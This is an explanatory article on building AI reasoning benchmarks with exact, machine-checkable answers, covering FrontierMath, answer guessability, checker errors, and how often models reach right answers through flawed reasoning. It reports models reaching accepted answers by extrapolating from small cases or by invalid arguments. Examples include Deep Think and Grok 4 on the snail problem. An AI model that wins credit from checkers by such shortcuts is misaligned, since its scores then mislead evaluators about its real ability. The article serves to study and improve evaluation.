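# Hard-to-guess, machine-checkable answers in tests of advanced AI reasoning

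## Why reasoning tests ask for answers a machine can check

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of problems used to compare AI models. Many of the hardest benchmarks, especially in mathematics, accept only answers that a computer program can mark: an exact number, an explicit object such as a graph or a polynomial, or a proof written in a formal language so that a computer can check every step. When the answer is a number, only that number affects the model's mark, even though the model may write dozens of pages of argument to reach it.

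Examiners of human students usually read the working, give partial credit for a good idea, and distrust a right answer with no working to support it. Evaluators of AI mostly gave this up because reading each solution takes too much labor.

### What it takes to mark advanced work

Almost any adult can mark long division, but perhaps only a few dozen people can judge a new argument in a specialised area of algebraic geometry. These experts have other jobs, and careful reading takes them days. They can also disagree in good faith about whether a skipped step is routine or a gap in the argument. Suppose a benchmark has 300 problems, and an evaluator gives five models four attempts at each, because models often answer differently on different tries. That makes 6,000 solutions. If an expert needs one day to mark each solution, the marking takes about 24 working years, and it has to be done again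 for the next generation of models.

The mathematical physicist Yang-Hui He (2026) wrote problems for FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, he credits the benchmark's size to the rule that every answer must be exact, which means nobody has to read a proof. First Proof, a project that has people check the proofs, works in batches of ten problems because of that checking.

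In October 2026, a release by OpenAI gave some idea of how far human readers can fall behind a model that writes proofs. The company published preprints on 372 open mathematical problems in one day. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 42% with a complete proof in Lean, the most used language for computer-checked proofs. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. Leech and his co-authors consider that error rate normal for frontier mathematics, but somebody still has to find the errors. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes the release's notice that some of the results without a Lean proof "could have issues". The model took about three hours of ordinary computing per result on average, and a specialist can easily take longer than that to read the first few pages.

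A model's answer may also be beyond its marker's expertise. Yang-Hui He, a professional who wrote research-level test problems, lists the first example of a "non-sofic" group among the results of summer 2026, but admits that it lies outside his field. This algebraic object had eluded mathematicians for about 30 years. A marker in his position can either trust a confident text or penalise what they fail to follow, and neither gives a usable score. By contrast, a program that checks an answer by multiplying two numbers works the same way whoever supplied them.

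Human marking is still possible. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students'. According to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), this went so smoothly that few people remarked on it. But the judges had only six problems to mark, and the Olympiad had refined its marking practice over decades. An evaluator using research mathematics has neither so few problems nor such an established way to mark them.

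### Items, keys, checkers and the gap

An *item* is one problem in a test, together with the rule for marking it. For example, a small problem might be to write 386,447 as a product of two whole numbers greater than 1. The *answer key* is the stored correct answer that an evaluator compares submissions with. In this example, it is 383 × 1,009. A *checker*, which some sources call a verifier, is a program that accepts or rejects a submission without human judgment.

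Even for this item, a checker can go wrong in two ways. If it compares the submission with the key character by character, it will reject 1,009 × 383, which is correct. This *false rejection* makes the model look weaker than it is. If the checker instead multiplies the two numbers but doesn't check that both are greater than 1, it will accept 1 × 386,447, a *false acceptance* that makes the model look stronger.

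The item also shows why checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. Without a faster method, a solver would divide 386,447 by the prime numbers in order: 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The first 75 primes fail, and the 76th, 383, works. Checking the result takes one multiplication. This difference in difficulty between finding a solution and checking it is called the *generator–verifier gap*, and for factoring it widens quickly as the numbers grow. A computer can multiply two numbers of several hundred digits in a fraction of a second, but if the two numbers are well chosen, recovering them from the product by standard methods would take far longer than anyone could wait.

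Test designers exploit the gap in different ways. With a stored key, the checker only compares answers, because the author solved the problem once in advance. Such an item can therefore ask only for something its author was able to work out. The factoring checker needs no key. It multiplies the submitted factors and tests whether the product is the original number, so it would work even if nobody knew the factors. An evaluator can use this kind of checker to pose unsolved problems, provided that a solution would be an object with testable properties. Formal proofs extend the same idea to general theorems, but both the question and the answer must be written in a formal language that a computer can check.

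The gap between the effort of finding an answer and the effort of checking it is much narrower for a proof in ordinary prose, because a reader has to reconstruct what the writer left out. When a model can write proofs faster than experts can read them, checking becomes the slow part.

### The formats an evaluator can choose from

| Format | Who or what marks it | What a repeat run costs | What it can show |
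|---|---|---|---|
| Exact known answer | A program compares the submission with the key | Computing time only | The model reached a result that the author already knew, by whatever route |
| Construction for an unsolved problem | A program tests the required properties; a mathematician confirms what passes | Computing time, plus expert time on the rare success | The model found an object that nobody had found before |
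| Formal proof | Lean's kernel, the small core of the language that decides whether a proof is valid | Computing time, which can be substantial | The formal statement is true; people must still confirm that it matches the original question |
| Graded written proof | Experts, or a *model grader*, meaning a language model that marks answers | Expert hours for every new submission, or computing time with less certainty | The argument holds, and a reader can follow it |
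| Judged open-ended work | People who know the job, by their own professional standard | Judges' time for every new piece of work | The finished work is good enough to use |

Automatically marked tests still cost money to run because the model uses computing power. FrontierMath allows a model up to a million tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) per problem, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The model then submits a short program that must output its answer within 30 seconds, and it scores one point or none. For constructions, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) specifies four runs per problem, and a mathematician confirms any solution before it enters the headline count. The formal-proof benchmark in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) has a budget of $300 for each of 68 open problems, or about $20,000 for one model's full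 run.

The top three rows differ from the bottom two in how much human attention they require. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. That left it with at least 66 pieces of work to assess, and a second attempt at each task would have doubled that number. On an exact-answer test, a second attempt adds no reading for people because a machine checks the answer.

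### FrontierMath, from 2% to saturation

AI testing has relied heavily on questions with exact known answers, and FrontierMath took this format about as far as any test has. Epoch AI built it with more than 60 mathematicians and released it on 7 November 2024, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). The best models at the time had *saturated* older mathematics tests, meaning they scored too high for the tests to separate them, but they solved less than 2% of FrontierMath's problems.

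That first set had 300 unpublished problems in three tiers, from hard undergraduate questions to exploratory ones fit for an advanced graduate student. Yang-Hui He remembers a general feeling that the set would be safe for years and that models would not pass 5%. Within months they scored 10 to 25%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that by October 2025 models had solved 57% of the problems at least once.

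Epoch AI opened Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, two of them public. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, each typically doing a few weeks of research and then turning the result into a question with a checkable answer. Yang-Hui He, one of thirty contributors who met in Berkeley that May, describes the required answer as a single exact number of some 20 digits or more; Epoch AI's own rules also allow symbolic expressions and other objects. Wolf (2025) reports in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that OpenAI's o4-mini led in July 2025 with 6.3%, or three of the 48 private problems. Models had solved three problems by then, and according to 量子位, all three solutions relied on correct assumptions without properly justifying them, which the checker could not detect.

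Scores rose over the next year. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems (13%), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 (31%), and the total solved by at least one model stood at 17, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38%, and the combined total rose to 20, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

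After that, scores rose steeply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports Tier 4 scores of 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. 量子位 reports 90.2% for Claude Fable 5. The tier now has 41 private problems, so each is worth about 2.4 points, which is the difference between the two Claude scores. GPT-6 Astra's score therefore means it missed one problem.

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra also solved the last unsolved Tier 4 problem, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that some model has solved each problem at least once. This is a weaker achievement than one model solving every problem in a single run, though a single-run score of 97.6% comes close.

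Scores from different dates are not strictly comparable. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows that the models' token budget was multiplied by ten in November 2025. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems, so some of the jump between spring and summer 2026 may come from better problems rather than better models. Neither change comes close to explaining a rise from three problems to all of them.

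Another worry is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. If this had helped its models, they should have done better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch AI kept to itself. But GPT-5.2 Pro solved only 18% of the problems OpenAI could see and 50% of the others. This is fairly good evidence that this model, at least, had not memorised the answers.

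### A right number and what lies behind it

Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University, wrote the problem that went unsolved the longest. He told 量子位 that AI systems had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas GPT-6 Astra's solution came quite close to his own. It took a human reader to judge the reasoning, because the checker would have awarded the same point if the model had reached the same number through a shortcut.

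Much valuable work also does not produce a numerical answer. In November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six leading models that attempted real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, although GPT-6.2 Astra is a successor to the model that nearly cleared Tier 4. Humanity's Last Exam is a large closed-answer test of expert knowledge, and its creators anticipated such a gap between test scores and real work. They wrote that high accuracy on their test "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities" (reprinted in University of Sydney, 2026).

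So an evaluator who accepts only checkable answers needs to find out which abilities the restriction leaves unmeasured and what a high score establishes about the rest.

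## Writing problems with numeric or other exact answers

Mathematicians mostly produce theorems, but a checker that compares answers cannot grade a theorem. The writer of an exact-answer problem therefore has to find a number or other definite object that a solver would struggle to produce without understanding the theorem behind it. Many good theorems have no such answer, so requiring one also limits which parts of mathematics a test can cover.

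### From a theorem to a number

The writer starts from a theorem or technique they know well and looks for a quantity that depends on it. They then fix the parameters, such as the number of variables or the upper limit of a count, so that the problem has only one correct answer and that answer has an exact form. Finally, they solve the problem by the intended method to catch their own mistakes and confirm that a solver using the same method can finish in reasonable time.

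A public sample problem for Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which Yang-Hui He reproduces, is an elaborate example of these steps. Its author, the number theorist Ken Ono, begins with two functions, one an infinite sum and the other built from an infinite product. A list of conditions determines two primes, 227 and 5, which fix the point at which the solver must take the limit of a certain combination of the functions. The limit is an algebraic number, meaning a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. Such a number has many written forms, which makes it awkward to mark. Ono therefore takes the simplest polynomial that has the limit as a root, evaluates it at the two primes, adds the results, raises the sum to the fourth power and divides by the size of a number system attached to the polynomial. The result is a single integer of some seventy digits, far above the tier's minimum of about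 20. The last few operations serve mostly to turn the limit into an answer that a program can compare and nobody will guess.

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) includes the instructions that 49 mathematicians followed when they wrote 100 research-level questions in April and May 2026. Each question needed a "unique, well-defined, unguessable answer", such as a number, a polynomial or a formula. Proofs and lists of necessary or sufficient conditions did not qualify. The organisers used "unguessable" to mean that a reader who had not worked out any details should have no realistic chance of finding the answer, even with several guesses. The difficulty could not come from computation alone, and the solution could not rely on unpublished work. Many contributors disliked that last rule because they would have preferred to write about their current research.

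The Leipzig contributors submitted each question with its answer, and five models then attempted it. If more than three answered correctly, the question was rejected. Contributors whose questions passed had to write a full solution, which was not used in marking. It was required only to make them think through their derivation, and in several cases it exposed a mistake in how the question was originally constructed.

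### Olympiad problems for a solver with a computer

Evan Chen, who helps to mark the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and blogs as vEnhance (2024), compares these problems with olympiad problems in a post called *FrontierMath*. A good olympiad problem requires a creative idea but no specialised theory, and the idea should take little work to carry out because contestants have only pencil and paper. FrontierMath problems also require a creative idea, but they reverse the other two criteria. They are designed for a solver who can run Python and consult a great deal of reference text, so they can require heavy computation and obscure knowledge.

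Many IMO problems have no short answer, and those that do usually have one that is easy to guess and hard to prove, so the IMO needs people to read the proofs. An answer can show more when the solver has a computer, because the problem can require a calculation that finishes only if the solver understands the structure well enough to write an efficient program. Evan Chen describes this as replacing "write a proof" with "implement an algorithm in code". The informatics olympiad and Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, already work this way.

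He does not think the replacement is perfect. A solver can write the right program without a proof by checking a few cases and assuming the rest follow the same pattern, a habit he calls "engineer's induction". He reports that FrontierMath's organisers were ruthless about rejecting problems that seemed solvable this way. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) introduces a benchmark called HorizonMath, whose problems must similarly resist computer algebra systems, numerical optimisation and naive searches.

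Solvers' ability to use computers has been changing quickly. When Stump and colleagues let models run code in spring 2026, the models tried brute force, ran out of time and generally did worse than they had without code. In September, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 of the 100 questions without a code interpreter and 90 with one. The second run also used a higher effort setting, so the interpreter may not account for the whole gain. Still, a bound set just beyond what this year's models can search can't be relied on to hold next year.

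### One kind of theorem, several bad questions

The question of which prime numbers have the form x² + 5y², where x and y are whole numbers, looks like good material for a test item. Euler conjectured, and Lagrange and Gauss proved, that these primes are 5 and all primes that leave a remainder of 1 or 9 when divided by 20.

Hagedorn (2022), in *Primes of the Form x²+ny² and the Geometry of (Convenient) Numbers*, gives a proof that is fairly short but still takes several ideas. The harder half starts with a prime p that leaves remainder 1 or 9 on division by 20. By the law of quadratic reciprocity, there is a whole number u for which u² + 5 is a multiple of p. Hagedorn then takes all pairs of whole numbers (a, b) for which a − ub is a multiple of p. For every such pair, a² + 5b² is also a multiple of p. The pairs form a regular grid of points in the plane, and by a theorem of Minkowski, a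 large enough ellipse around the origin must contain another grid point. The ellipse Hagedorn needs is small enough that a² + 5b² can only be p or 2p at that point. It can't be 2p, because 2p leaves remainder 2 or 3 on division by 5 and a² + 5b² never does. So a² + 5b² equals p, as required.

A solver can skip all of this by spotting a pattern. After 5, the first primes of the form are 29, 41, 61, 89 and 101, which leave remainders of 9, 1, 1, 9 and 1 when divided by 20. If the item asks how many primes below a billion have the form, the answer is about 12.7 million, and nobody would guess the exact figure. But a solver who trusts the pattern can find it with a short program that counts primes by their remainders. Raising the bound makes the program slower but doesn't hide the pattern.

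Choosing a different multiplier helps only to a limited extent. For x² + 93y², Hagedorn lists 15 permitted remainders on division by 372. Few people would spot them by eye, but a program that tabulates remainders would show them at once. Mathematicians know of 65 multipliers with a rule of this kind, the largest of which is 1,848.

So the writer might ask instead about primes of the form x² + 14y², which no rule based on remainders can identify, whatever the divisor. The primes 113 and 281 both leave remainder 1 on division by 56, yet 281 is 15² + 14 × 2², while no whole numbers x and y give 113. Cox (2013) shows in *Primes of the Form x²+ny²* that an odd prime p other than 7 has this form exactly when it meets a condition on its remainder and (z² + 1)² − 8 is a multiple of p for some whole number z. Hardly anyone would guess this rule from a list of primes. The proof uses class field theory,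 an advanced branch of number theory. According to the textbook *An introduction to the algebra of rings and fields* (2025), extra conditions like the one on z are avoidable for small multipliers of y² but "eventually become necessary".

The solver doesn't need the criterion. If the item asks for a count below one million, x is at most 1,000 and y at most 267, so a computer can try all of the roughly 210,000 pairs in about a second. Raising the bound makes the count harder for the writer too. The criterion tests one prime at a time, so a count that uses it has to go through the primes much as the brute-force program does. Knowing the criterion gives no obvious gain in speed, so a count does little to separate people who know it from people who don't.

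Other questions about the same theorem have other problems. The writer could ask whether one particular 200-digit prime has the form, but a random guess would be right half the time. The writer could ask for x and y, but Cornacchia's algorithm, a standard method from 1908, finds them quickly without class field theory. The writer could also pick a larger multiplier and ask for the polynomial that replaces (z² + 1)² − 8. Many polynomials would work, so the writer would have to specify one to make the answer unique, and common algebra software has a command for producing such polynomials anyway.

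An item can therefore leak its answer because there are few options, because small cases show the pattern, or because a program can search every case. A *guess-resistant* item has none of these weaknesses. Requiring a 20-digit answer is useful but not enough, because length protects only against lucky guesses. Even with written rules and expert authors, Stump and colleagues found that several of their questions had so few possible answers that a solver could guess them rather easily.

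The theorem about x² + 14y² is good mathematics but makes a poor test item. A theorem converts well when it makes an infeasible calculation feasible and when the small cases that can be computed directly do not reveal the answer. Many important theorems meet neither condition. They explain why something is true, or show that something exists, without making any number easier to compute.

### Rewriting contest problems

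Writing new research-level items is slow, so some teams convert olympiad problems instead. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 such problems, 100 each from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. The originals may be in models' training data, so the team changed names, numbers and wording, and sometimes added irrelevant information. The five models they tested on both versions scored between 1.8 and 3.5 percentage points lower on the altered problems.

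Many olympiad problems ask for a proof, a yes or no, or a description of all solutions. The team rewrote these to ask for a sum, a count or a smallest case. One original problem asks which whole numbers m have a certain divisibility property, and the answer is all odd numbers and all powers of 2. The new version asks how many such m lie between 2 and 2,000. There are 999 odd numbers and ten powers of 2, so the answer is 1,009. A machine can easily check this number, but the change does less to prevent guessing, because a solver who only suspects the pattern after trying small values of m can still get 1,009.

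Another rewrite shows the same weakness more clearly. The original concerns an expression that equals 0 when m is odd and 1 when m is even. In the new version, the solver adds the squares of its values for m from 1 to 2,025, which gives 1,012. A model is unlikely to guess this number by chance, as Luong and colleagues note, but a solver can plug in m = 1, 2, 3 and 4, see 0, 1, 0, 1, and count the even numbers up to 2,025.

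Some of the new answers are also small. A hard question about whether a certain whole number exists became a request for the smallest such number, which is 3, and a guesser would try that early. In geometry, a proof that an angle is 45° became a request for a third of the angle, which can be found by measuring an accurate drawing.

Chen, Qin and Shu (2025) went further in *RIMO*, recasting 335 IMO problems so that every answer is a single integer. For example, a proof that several circles meet in a point may become a question about how many points they share. One printed sample concerns an n × n table of whole numbers whose entries add up to n²(n − 1)/4 exactly when n + 1 is prime. The rewritten question asks for the smallest n, starting from 1, that has this property and is not itself prime. The answer key lists 4, which a solver can find by filling in a few small tables by hand, but the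 correct answer is 1. For n = 1, the table's single entry is 0, the formula also gives 0, and 1 is not prime. The original problem asks only for every n with the property, so the rewrite introduced the error.

Despite these weaknesses, IMO-AnswerBench clearly separated models, with scores in 2025 ranging from 22% to 80%. It is less clear how much of that spread came from deriving answers and how much from guessing them. Luong and colleagues acknowledge that guessing a short answer is often much easier than deriving it, and they built a companion test that requires full proofs.

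### Exact answers in physics

Even in physics, where numeric answers are common, the most elegant results often take the same few values, such as 0, 1/2 or π, whatever the system and whatever method the solver used. For example, materials with completely different microscopic details can have the same "topological number", a quantity that small changes to a material don't affect. A model trained on enough physics text can therefore guess one of these values without calculating anything.

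*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents 71 challenges with answers designed to be hard to guess and checkable by machine. More than 50 physicists drew the challenges from their own research, at the level of a first project for a graduate student. Each answer usually includes at least one quantity specific to the system being studied, such as a decimal to several places, a large integer or a complicated formula. When a formula has too many equivalent forms, the model submits a short Python function and the checker runs it on test cases. If a yes-or-no question is unavoidable, the writers ask several related ones and give credit only when all the answers are right.

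The published example concerns a code that stores two logical quantum bits in four physical ones and can detect errors but not correct them. A circuit with five two-bit gates prepares the starting state, and each gate introduces an error with probability p. The task is to find how accurate the prepared state is, counting only the runs in which no error is detected. The answer is very hard to guess because it is 1 minus a ratio of two polynomials in p, with coefficients such as 253952/50625.

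A program can find the formula by brute force, though. Each of the five gates has 16 possible outcomes (no error or one of 15 errors), which gives about a million combinations. The search does little harm here because the program returns the right formula only if the solver has correctly modelled the circuit, the errors and the runs to discard, which is the physics the item is meant to test. Exhaustive search is a leak when it lets the solver avoid the intended reasoning, as it does with x² + 14y².

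The writers also wanted answers that a web search would not find, and early results suggest they succeeded. In September 2025, GPT-5 solved 10.6% of the challenges when it could run code, and adding web search raised this only to 12.6%. Preparing a challenge this carefully took more than 40 hours of expert work on average, according to Zhu and colleagues.

### Fields that convert badly

In *IMProofBench*, which proposes a benchmark of written proofs, the mathematician Johannes Schmitt objects that short answers do not represent how mathematicians work and that shortcuts can make a question easier than its author intended. He also considers short answers biased against abstract areas, such as set theory and logic, that often yield no numbers.

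Logic is poorly suited to this format. A typical result in set theory is that the standard axioms can neither prove nor refute some statement, which is easy to guess because the only other options are that they prove it or that they refute it. Much of analysis is also hard to test this way, because its theorems often state that a solution exists or that one quantity never exceeds some constant times another. Where the exact constant matters, a solver can sometimes approximate it numerically and recognise the value. The format also excludes most geometry proofs. Luong and colleagues acknowledge that their geometry problems lean towards calculating angles and side lengths because of the short-answer format, although most olympiad geometry asks for a proof.

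The Leipzig questions show a similar imbalance. Of the 100 questions, some of which have more than one label, 36 are labelled algebraic geometry and 22 algebraic combinatorics. Analysis and topology have three each, metric geometry has one, and logic and set theory have none. The format is probably not the only cause, since the project grew out of a combinatorics meeting and its organisers chose whom to invite.

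The format can also favour certain skills within a field. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* makes this point about AIME, an American school contest in which every answer is an integer. According to the post, the main idea is almost always obvious to someone who has seen enough similar problems, and the hard part is calculating correctly under time pressure. FrontierMath problems demand far more than that, but a numeric answer still favours solvers who calculate well.

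Defenders of exact answers can reply that a careful writer reaches abstract areas through *invariants*, the numbers or algebraic objects that mathematicians attach to an abstract structure and that stay the same however one describes it. One Leipzig question in abstract algebra takes all the points in 20-dimensional space that have at least six coordinates equal to one another, and considers the polynomials that vanish on them. A limited set of these polynomials generates all the rest. The generators satisfy relations, and those relations satisfy further relations. The question asks, in effect, how many independent relations there are at this second level, so the answer is a whole number.

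Schmitt's own proposal partly supports this reply. He attaches short sub-questions to each proof problem as a low-effort fallback, ideally ones that a solver can answer fully only by solving the main problem. In one example, the main problem is to classify the pieces that make up a certain geometric space, and the sub-questions are to count the pieces in three specific cases.

His other examples are easier to answer without the intended reasoning. One asks for a formula that counts a family of graphs, with sub-questions about its values at 3, 8 and 1,000. The formula is a polynomial whose coefficients repeat in a cycle of six, so a solver could count the graphs for small cases by computer, fit the formula and extrapolate. Another asks, in four yes-or-no questions, whether a claim holds for all finite groups, all finite abelian groups, all finite cyclic groups and a further class. A claim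 that holds for all finite groups also holds for the abelian ones, and a claim that holds for the abelian ones also holds for the cyclic ones, so at most eight of the 16 combinations of answers are consistent.

The reply is most convincing in fields with many computable invariants, such as algebraic geometry and representation theory. Logic has fewer. A writer can ask how many different countable structures satisfy a given set of axioms, but the answer is usually one, some other small number or infinity. They can also ask for a finite consequence of a set-theoretic argument, but finding it may require more combinatorics than set theory.

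## Measuring how easily an answer can be guessed

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), an analysis of repeated runs, puts the success rate of random guessing on FrontierMath at about 0% in a note. That is reasonable for a guesser who picks numbers at random, because FrontierMath's answers are long, but a language model is more likely to extrapolate from small cases or half-remember a related result. An item's *guess probability*, g, is the chance that a solver who lacks the intended reasoning still submits the accepted answer. It depends more on how well such shortcuts work on the item than on the length of the answer.

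### Shortcuts to long and short answers

Every answer on AIME, an American school math contest, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a small model with four billion parameters give final answers without any working, and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. Across four sets of contest problems, one of them from AIME, those 64 included the right answer for between 33% and 73% of the problems. The team attributes much of this to memory, since the model's training data probably included many of the problems. Using private problems reduces this advantage over random guessing, but may not eliminate it. For a problem whose answer was 540, the model's candidates included 600, 900, 1,080, 960 and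 480, so it seems to have narrowed down what kind of number the answer could be.

Models also extrapolate from small cases. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* describes a problem about stack-sorting, a simple procedure that partly sorts a list. Deep Think, a Google model, sometimes recalled the formula it needed. When it tried to derive the formula, it succeeded only by computing values for short lists and extrapolating. A formula found this way gives the full answer, however many digits the question requires. This problem was easier than a normal FrontierMath problem, and Epoch AI designs those to resist extrapolation.

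The probability g of guessing an answer depends on the kind of solver as well as the item. In a 2024 olympiad problem, a snail has to cross a board with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Monsters hide in 2,022 of the cells, one in every row except the first and last, with at most one in any column. Meeting a monster sends the snail back to the start, but it remembers where the monster was. Contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing. Going straight down one column after another takes up to 2,023 attempts. The correct answer is just 3, but few people would guess it. Deep Think answered 3 in four runs out of ten, with completely wrong reasoning each time. It sent the snail down two neighbouring columns and then argued that some third attempt must succeed. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* reports that Grok 4, from xAI, also reached 3 several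 times in ten runs, using an invalid strategy that starts the same way. On this item, g was therefore around 40% for Deep Think and probably far lower for a typical human contestant.

### Attacking an item before using it

An evaluator can estimate g by asking experts and models to get the item's answer any way they can without solving it. One method is to shrink the problem until a program can solve it exhaustively, then look for a pattern. This works on the snail problem because the answer is also 3 for similar boards of other sizes. Another is to estimate the answer numerically and search for a simple expression that matches the first few digits. A solver can also assume something plausible without proving it, such as that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral.

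The evaluator should also try the item with a key condition deleted. If solvers still reach the accepted answer, either the condition doesn't matter or the wording gives the answer away. The answer-only test by Mang and colleagues is similar, but it removes the working instead of the information.

For each attack, the evaluator records hits and attempts, then uses the highest success rate as the estimate of g, since a model is free to use whichever attack works. Experts are most useful for inventing attacks, and models for running them many times. If 100 attempts produce no hits, g could still be as high as about 3%, and ruling out values above 1% takes roughly 300 attempts without a hit. Someone also has to read the hits to check that they were guesses, because a strong model told to take shortcuts may solve the problem properly. The estimate can become outdated, because a new model may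 be better at spotting patterns than the ones that attacked the item.

Benchmark builders already do parts of this. Stump and colleagues had two models check each Leipzig question against the submission rules, including the rule about guessing, before any model attempted it. For the physics benchmark CritPt, Zhu and colleagues had physicists and AI researchers read model responses together to look for loopholes. Neither procedure produces a hit rate for each item, which the arithmetic below requires.

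### What a small guess probability does to a score

Suppose a model truly solves a share s of the items and guesses on the rest, succeeding with probability g. Its score is s + (1 − s)g, and the fraction of its correct answers that reflect real solutions is

s / (s + (1 − s)g).

Suppose a test has 290 items and a model has a 1% chance of guessing the answer to any item it can't solve (g = 1%). A model that can solve 2% of the items solves about six and guesses about three more, so only 67% of its correct answers come from solving the problem. That share rises to 99% for a model that can solve half the items, because it solves 145 and guesses only one or two more.

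| Share truly solved | g = 0.1% | g = 1% | g = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% real | 67% real | 29% real |
| 10% | 99% real | 92% real | 69% real |
| 50% | 99.9% real | 99% real | 95% real |

Guessing therefore distorts a score most when the test is hardest, as FrontierMath was at its launch.

Extra attempts make a correct guess more likely to count if the model gets credit for any success. The post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* cites a score of 20% for OpenAI's o3-mini "given 8 tries". With g = 1%, the chance of at least one correct guess in eight tries is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. On a test of 290 items, a model that can't solve any of them would get about 22 right on average by guessing.

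If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a study of how training changes the range of problems a model can solve, gives the standard way to estimate this chance from a larger batch of attempts. If c of n attempts succeeded, the estimate is the probability that k attempts chosen at random from the n include at least one success. A single lucky success in 20 attempts therefore earns 40% of the credit for an item in an eight-attempt score.

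The figure of 7.7% assumes that attempts are independent and that all items are equally guessable, and neither is likely to hold exactly. A model that makes the same wrong guess eight times gains nothing from the repeats. If it always guesses 1% of the items correctly and never guesses the others, its average g is still 1%, but eight attempts score no higher than one. A model that can see which guesses failed can try a new candidate each time, and so does slightly better than the formula predicts.

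In a comment under the *Don't over-update* post, a contributor who wrote one of FrontierMath's public sample problems said that items "vary greatly in guessability". The contributor had treated resistance to guessing as a critical constraint, but reported that the mathematician Daniel Litt had written that he did not fully internalise the requirement. The evidence about Litt is second-hand, and neither remark includes a rate of correct guesses. Still, the comment suggests that a benchmark with a low average guess rate could contain a few items as easy to guess as the snail problem.

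### Reading the work behind correct answers

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) checks how often a correct answer comes with sound reasoning. It uses the fraction D/C, where C is the number of correct answers and D is the number of those whose reasoning is also correct. This fraction is the closest thing to a direct measurement of the formula above.

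Models of 2024 and 2025 often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), human checkers read 117 correct answers to olympiad-style problems and judged the reasoning sound in about half. In one group of problems, none of the 13 correct answers had sound reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues of 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. When the final answer was right, the whole solution was right only 12.5% of the time for OpenAI's o1, 14.3% for o3-mini, and never for three other models. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50 to 69% of correct answers, depending on the model, but it covers only models with seven or eight billion parameters and includes questions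 outside mathematics.

Flawed reasoning is not always guessing, though. Mang and colleagues sorted 131 flaws in their small model's solutions that reached the correct answer. In 21 cases the model gave the right expression without deriving it, and in another 21 it tested a few values and declared a general rule. Those look like guesses. But the largest group, 34 flaws, was skipped checks, such as dividing by x without confirming that x isn't zero, and 15 more were errors that didn't affect the answer. An olympiad judge might deduct marks for these, but the solver may still have understood the problem.

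The same team tested stronger models on 32 problems that the small model had only got right by unsound reasoning. GPT-5 gave 29 correct answers, four of which it reached by unsound reasoning. o4-mini gave 25 correct answers, 12 of them by unsound reasoning. Because the team chose the problems to expose this fault, an ordinary test would probably show a lower rate. Both models are more than a year old, and the stronger one did much better, so the rate may well have fallen since.

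### What 127 runs of FrontierMath showed

In an October 2025 analysis, Epoch AI counted how many of the 290 private problems in FrontierMath's first three tiers any model had ever solved. GPT-5 solved 29% of them in a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. Adding 95 runs of other models and set-ups brought the total to 165 problems, or 57%. Epoch AI guessed that with further runs of the same models, the total would level off below 70%.

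The 2025 analysis is now out of date as a forecast for newer models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, whereas the 2025 analysis had allowed for 10%. Some of the unsolved problems may therefore have been impossible to get right. It remains an open question whether a single success in many runs shows that a model can solve a problem, as Epoch AI assumed, or only that it got lucky.

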